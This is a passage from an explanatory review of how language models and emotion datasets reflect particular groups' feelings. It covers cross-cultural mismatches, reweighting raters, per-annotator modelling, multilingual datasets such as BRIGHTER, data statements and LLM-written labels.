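There is much less evidence that models have Western feelings. GPT-4's guilt about tipping and its anger about arranged marriages fit the claim. The reversed pattern for European Americans, GPT-4's better match with Mexicans than with Americans, and GPT-4o's better reading of Malawian than American accounts don't fit it. Westerners also differ from each other more than the claim implies. Germans labelled 87% of CuLEmo's events neutral, while Americans labelled only about half neutral.

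People in other countries do not all differ from Americans in the same direction. In *Sino-India difference in collectivism and its association with cultural heritage concerning argumentation*, Chinese participants scored 1.38 on a measure of the tendency to feel engaging rather than disengaging emotions, compared with 0.63 for Americans and 0.19 for Indians. Salvador and colleagues found that Japanese participants expressed guilt and shame more, and positive emotions less, than both Latin Americans and European Americans did. A model that moved away from American answers could end up further from Indian or Japanese answers, depending on the direction.

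Later training may make models answer in a friendlier way, whatever persona they adopt. People who compare a chatbot's answers probably reward warmth, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the high closeness ratings. In their study, positive engaging emotions were stronger than negative ones, and the gap was wider for every model than for people. The cheerful tweets about mask mandates in He and colleagues' study also fit this explanation.

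Friendliness can't explain everything. GPT-4o recognised only half of the anger that ISEAR's writers had reported and labelled too many events as sadness, which is gentler than anger but still negative. GPT-4 also predicted anger about arranged marriages in four countries where the label was neutral. Giving a model the same survey before and after its later training would test this directly, but none of these studies did that.

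Narrow answers and translation explain parts of the mismatch but not its overall direction. A model that always gives its most likely answer may hide a real difference between two countries or exaggerate a small one. But Qwen's more varied answers matched people less well, so narrowness wasn't the only problem. Poor translation could explain GPT-4's cheerful answer about confronting a friend, but not the European American result, because those prompts were written in English.

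These explanations may apply differently to newer models. None of the five studies that tested models included the leading commercial models of late 2026. REGARD tested the most recent models of the five, including Gemma 4, Qwen 3.6 and GLM-4.7, but did not compare them with how people in different countries feel. The most recent models compared directly with people from several countries were those in the social emotions study, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3, released in 2025.

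## Changing the data: what repairs achieve

A model can answer like a group of people without having learned from them. A firmer test of whether it learned from them is to change who supplies the data, retrain the model and see whether its answers change. Attempts to repair skewed data do this, so they also test whose emotional associations a model learns. Ali and colleagues, for example, trained separate models on different groups' ratings. Most other repairs change the texts or the amount of data along with the people, which makes their results harder to interpret.

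### Giving some raters more weight

The cheapest repair keeps the same raters and changes how much each one counts. Pollsters do this when too few young people answer a survey, and call it post-stratification. They divide the sample into groups and give each member a weight:

weight = group's share of the population ÷ group's share of the sample

*Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models* (2019) lists this among the remedies for unrepresentative language data.

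Suppose 20 people rate a word and only two are over 50, although people over 50 make up 35% of the population. To match the population, each older rater gets a weight of 0.35 ÷ 0.10 = 3.5, and each younger one gets 0.65 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.72. Each older rater then supplies 17.5% of the score. If one of them misreads the scale and answers 8 instead of 4, the score moves by 0.7 points, compared with 0.2 before weighting.

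The effective number of ratings measures this loss of precision. It is the number of equally weighted ratings that would give an equally precise average, where w is each rating's share of the total weight:

effective number = 1 ÷ sum of w² = 1 ÷ (2 × 0.175² + 18 × 0.0361²) ≈ 12

Weighting therefore reduces precision as much as discarding eight of the 20 ratings would. Without weighting, the score is off by a quarter of the gap between older and younger people's average ratings (0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25). If ratings vary as much as the valence ratings in Warriner and colleagues' list, weighting the ratings for a single word removes more error than it adds only when that gap exceeds about 1.25 points. With a gap of half a point, weighting would usually make the word's score less accurate. It could still improve an average over thousands of words, where most of the noise cancels out but the error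 from having too few older raters doesn't.

Balancing men and women usually reduces the effective number of ratings much less. With eight ratings from men and 13 from women, giving each group half the total weight leaves an effective number of almost 20 out of 21.

Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested whether weighting the raters changes a trained model. They used real people's offensive language and hate speech labels for 3,000 tweets to simulate a population in which half the people were more tolerant than the real annotators and half were more sensitive. They then trained the same small model on four sets of labels. The first had six tolerant and six sensitive labels per tweet. The next two had too many tolerant labels, with six tolerant to three sensitive in one and nine to three in the other. The fourth was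 the six-to-three set with each sensitive label copied once.

The unbalanced labels made the model worse at estimating what share of people would find a tweet offensive, and its error grew as the difference between the two types of rater increased. Duplicating the sensitive raters' labels reduced the error to about what it was with the balanced set. The tweets and the type of model stayed the same, so this is good evidence that a model can inherit a skew in its raters. But the raters were simulated, and the researchers chose how much they differed.

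A developer who checked only the model's yes-or-no answers would have missed the problem, because the scores for those answers hardly differed. Suppose 20% of tolerant people and 80% of sensitive people find a tweet offensive, which makes half the population overall. In the set with nine tolerant annotators for every three sensitive ones, about 35% of the tweet's labels will say "offensive". That estimate is about 15 percentage points too low, but a skew of this size changes the majority's answer only for tweets that divide people fairly evenly.

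The repair didn't help with hate speech over the whole set of tweets, probably because annotators reported hate speech in only about a sixth of their labels. It did seem to help on tweets where the annotators were split roughly evenly. Copying labels also adds no information. When six labels are counted once and three are counted twice, the effective number of labels is eight, fewer than the nine that people supplied.

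Weighting also can't represent a group nobody recruited. If a sample has no one over 75, the formula divides by zero. A very small group is almost as bad. *Everyone's Voice Matters* (2023) reports that 7% of Social Chemistry's annotators were Black, or about ten of the 137. Doubling their weight would make the results depend more on those ten people without adding any information about other Black Americans. The two raters over 50 in the example above may also be unusual for their age, since they do paid tasks online, but the formula treats them as typical.

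### Keeping each person's answer

Researchers can reweight a dataset only if it still contains each annotator's answers. POPQUORN keeps these answers and, according to Schäfer and colleagues, has 45,000 ratings from 1,484 people, along with each person's gender, race, age, occupation and education. But its creators had first removed annotators whom a program flagged as unreliable, and some of those people may just have disagreed with everyone else.

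Warriner and colleagues' word list gives separate scores for men and women, older and younger raters, and more and less educated raters. Someone measuring the mood of posts about guns could run the analysis once with the men's scores and once with the women's. If the conclusion changes, it depends on whose feelings the scores record. This check takes almost no extra work, but it works better for long texts than for single words, because each word has so few ratings that the gap between men's and women's averages has a standard error of about 0.75 points.

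Developers can also train a model to predict how answers are distributed, for example that 60% of people find a post sad, 30% find it angry and 10% find it surprising. Three annotators are too few to give such fine proportions, so *Subjective Crowd Disagreements for Subjective Data* (2023) proposes pooling the answers to similar posts. In one test using Facebook reactions, a post about the search for a child taken into the water had received 795 "sad" reactions. When the method grouped posts by their reactions alone, it predicted that 91% of the post's reactions would be "sad", but the figure fell sharply under other settings. Overall, pooling helped to predict the spread of answers, but the results for single labels were mixed.

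A distribution doesn't record who gave which answer. A model with a separate output for each annotator keeps that information, so a developer can average the outputs with any weights, for example to match a country's age profile. But the model has learned only how the people in the dataset answer. To predict how someone new would answer, it needs to generalise from their background, but Orlikowski and colleagues found that adding demographic groups to such a model didn't significantly improve it.

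*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) offers an explanation for such results. The researchers prompted nine language models and trained four small ones to predict whether particular people would find a text offensive, using three datasets that averaged between 9 and 81 ratings per text. Some versions were given only the text. Others were also given the person's demographic profile, and a third kind had to reason about how that background might matter.

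| Measure | Text only | With profile | With profile and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for individuals, prompted | .587 | .589 | .588 |
| Accuracy for individuals, trained | .583 | .580 | .565 |
| Accuracy for all raters combined, prompted | .673 | .680 | .690 |
| Accuracy for all raters combined, trained | .684 | .673 | .686 |
| Squared error for all raters combined, prompted | .191 | .132 | .128 |
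| Squared error for all raters combined, trained | .120 | .095 | .075 |

Accuracy here gives equal weight to offensive and inoffensive texts, so guessing would score .5. Profiles didn't help the models predict individuals, but profiles combined with reasoning cut about a third of the error in estimating the share of people offended. Wang and colleagues argue that group differences are real but small, so individual differences obscure them until many answers are averaged. In their data, no single trait explained more than 6.2% of the disagreement about a text. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups.

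Some of that improvement may not come from knowledge about groups. Suppose half the raters find a text offensive. A model that is given only the text and outputs "yes" every time estimates the share at 100%, for a squared error of 0.25. If irrelevant details in the profiles made it output "yes" for a random half of the raters, its error would fall to zero. This explanation would fit the much smaller gains in accuracy. Giving the models other people's profiles would show how much of the improvement depends on having the right ones.

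### Collecting labels from local speakers

None of these methods helps with a language for which nobody has collected labels. For *BRIGHTER*, Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues (2025) assembled nearly 100,000 texts in 28 languages, many of them African or Asian. Fluent speakers marked which of six emotions the writer seemed to feel, and how strongly, on a scale from 0 to 3.

The English data had 122 annotators, all from Mechanical Turk, and the Ukrainian data had 106, all from the platform Toloka. Such platforms have few speakers of many of the other languages, so the researchers recruited annotators for those languages directly. In 13 of the 28 languages, the whole dataset had only three annotators. The researchers don't report the annotators' age, gender or education.

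An emotion counts as present if at least two annotators mark it and its average strength is above 0.5. If one of three annotators sees intense anger and the others see none, the final label omits anger. But the individual answers are public, so other researchers can recover that annotator's answer.

*SemEval-2025 Task 11* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that also used the data. In one track, teams could train their systems on labels in the language being tested, while in another they could use only labels from other languages. The BRIGHTER team ran a similar comparison with LaBSE, an older multilingual model. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

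| Language | Annotators | LaBSE, other languages' labels | LaBSE, local labels | Best entry, other languages' labels | Best entry, local labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 122 | 36.7 | 64.2 | 79.7 | 82.3 |
| Hausa | 5 | 38.5 | 58.5 | 70.9 | 75.1 |
| Marathi | 4 | 74.7 | 80.8 | 90.3 | 88.4 |
| Igbo | 3 | 18.1 | 45.9 | 60.5 | 60.0 |
| Kinyarwanda | 3 | 30.4 | 50.6 | 50.8 | 65.7 |
| Swahili | 3 | 21.7 | 27.5 | 38.1 | 38.6 |
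| Yoruba | 3 | 11.6 | 32.6 | 36.0 | 46.1 |

Local labels raised LaBSE's average score from about 40 to 50 across 23 languages, excluding Romanian, whose published scores are identical with and without them. The best competition entries gained only about 4 points on average across 28 languages, and gained nothing in eight. Stronger models may need local labels less, but the comparison is rough because the tracks with and without local labels mostly had different winners.

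These gains are useful to anyone building software for Kinyarwanda speakers, but they don't show that Kinyarwanda speakers feel differently from other people, because a model also learns vocabulary, topics and how often each emotion occurs from local training data. The same three people also supplied the Kinyarwanda labels for both training and testing, so a model could score better by learning their personal habits, as one classifier in Ding and colleagues' study apparently did. A fairer test would use labels from Kinyarwanda speakers who had no part in the training data.

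Some of the data are also less local than they look. The Emakhuwa headlines are translations of the Mozambican Portuguese ones. In the final version of *BRIGHTER*, each set has 151 headlines labelled with anger, 332 with joy and 107 with disgust, so the researchers probably copied the labels from the Portuguese set. If so, the Emakhuwa labels record how people read the headlines in Portuguese.

A larger local panel can still be unrepresentative. For *Hotter and Colder*, Friðriksdóttir, Nielsen and Einarsson (2025) recruited 170 volunteers to label Icelandic blog comments. Men and women were almost equally represented, and the average age was about 38. But 65% had a university degree, and most had come through Facebook groups, where the advertisements stressed fighting hate speech and online abuse. People with strong views on abuse may have been more likely to sign up. A minority of the volunteers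 also did most of the labelling, since the average volunteer gave 114 labels but the median was about 28.

Local graduates are less likely than foreign crowdworkers to misread slang or miss a custom. But if they react differently from other people in their country, the labels will still be skewed. This skew could be smaller or larger than the error from using foreign annotators, depending on how much graduates differ from everyone else. That difference has to be measured, but languages with three annotators have too few to measure it.

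### Recording who the annotators were

A data statement describes who wrote the texts in a dataset and who annotated them. Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed the idea in 2018. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues found that most of the emotion papers they reviewed had no data statement, and they named only six papers that collected demographic details.

A data statement doesn't change any labels, but it makes other repairs possible. Post-stratification, for example, requires knowing each group's share of the sample. BRIGHTER's individual answers are public, but nobody can reweight them by age without knowing the annotators' ages.

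The main risk is to annotators' privacy. Mohammad recommends reporting their details only in aggregate. That protects people in a panel of several hundred, but if the panel is three speakers of a small language, an age range, a gender split and a home region could identify them. Mohammad also advises developers to recruit people from under-represented groups, which addresses the problem that weighting and documentation can't solve.

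### Labels from language models

Developers can have a language model write the labels instead of recruiting people. In *Rethinking Emotion Annotations in the Era of Large Language Models*, Niu, El-Tawil and colleagues (2024) took 990 texts that GPT-4 and human annotators had labeled with different emotions. They showed both labels to 59 American English speakers without saying which was which, and the speakers generally preferred GPT-4's.

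This shows that American evaluators found GPT-4's labels reasonable, not that the labels were right. Some of the texts came from the ISEAR survey, where the human label is the emotion the writer reported, so an evaluator who preferred GPT-4's label was disagreeing with the writer. Other texts came from GoEmotions, whose annotators lived in India, so the evaluators may have preferred a reading closer to their own.

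Niu and colleagues also tried using GPT-4 to shorten the list of emotions that annotators choose from, and to flag human labels that looked wrong. Their results suggest that this can reduce annotators' work and produce better training data. But shortening the list can also remove a minority's reading before anyone records it. If 30% of readers would mark a post as embarrassed and GPT-4 leaves embarrassment off the list, the recorded share falls to zero, and the annotators will seem to agree more than they do.

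In the Icelandic project, GPT-4o mini labelled about 800,000 comments, and volunteers then checked mostly those it had rated at either end of the scale. Its labels agreed fairly well with theirs on anger (a kappa of .72) and joy (.69), but poorly on surprise (.35) and sympathy (.25). The Icelandic word for sympathy, *samúð*, tends to mean condolences after a death, so the volunteers may have applied the label more narrowly than the model did. A program trained on all 800,000 automatic labels would learn the model's use of the label.

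Volunteers could also compare their answers with the model's as they worked. They were instructed to rely on their own judgement, but seeing the model's answers may have influenced some of them.

A model's associations can enter the training data even when people supply every label. To train their small models, Wang and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 the raters' answers and had it write reasoning to explain them. The Japanese raters said only whether they found the posts offensive, so when one of the small models explains why a Japanese reader might find a post offensive, the explanation is based on Claude's idea of Japanese readers.

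If developers then use that model to label the next dataset, another model trained on that dataset can learn its mistakes. Comparing the two models won't reveal a mistake they share. To find it, developers need labels from people who haven't seen either model's answers, including people from the groups whose feelings the models are supposed to predict.
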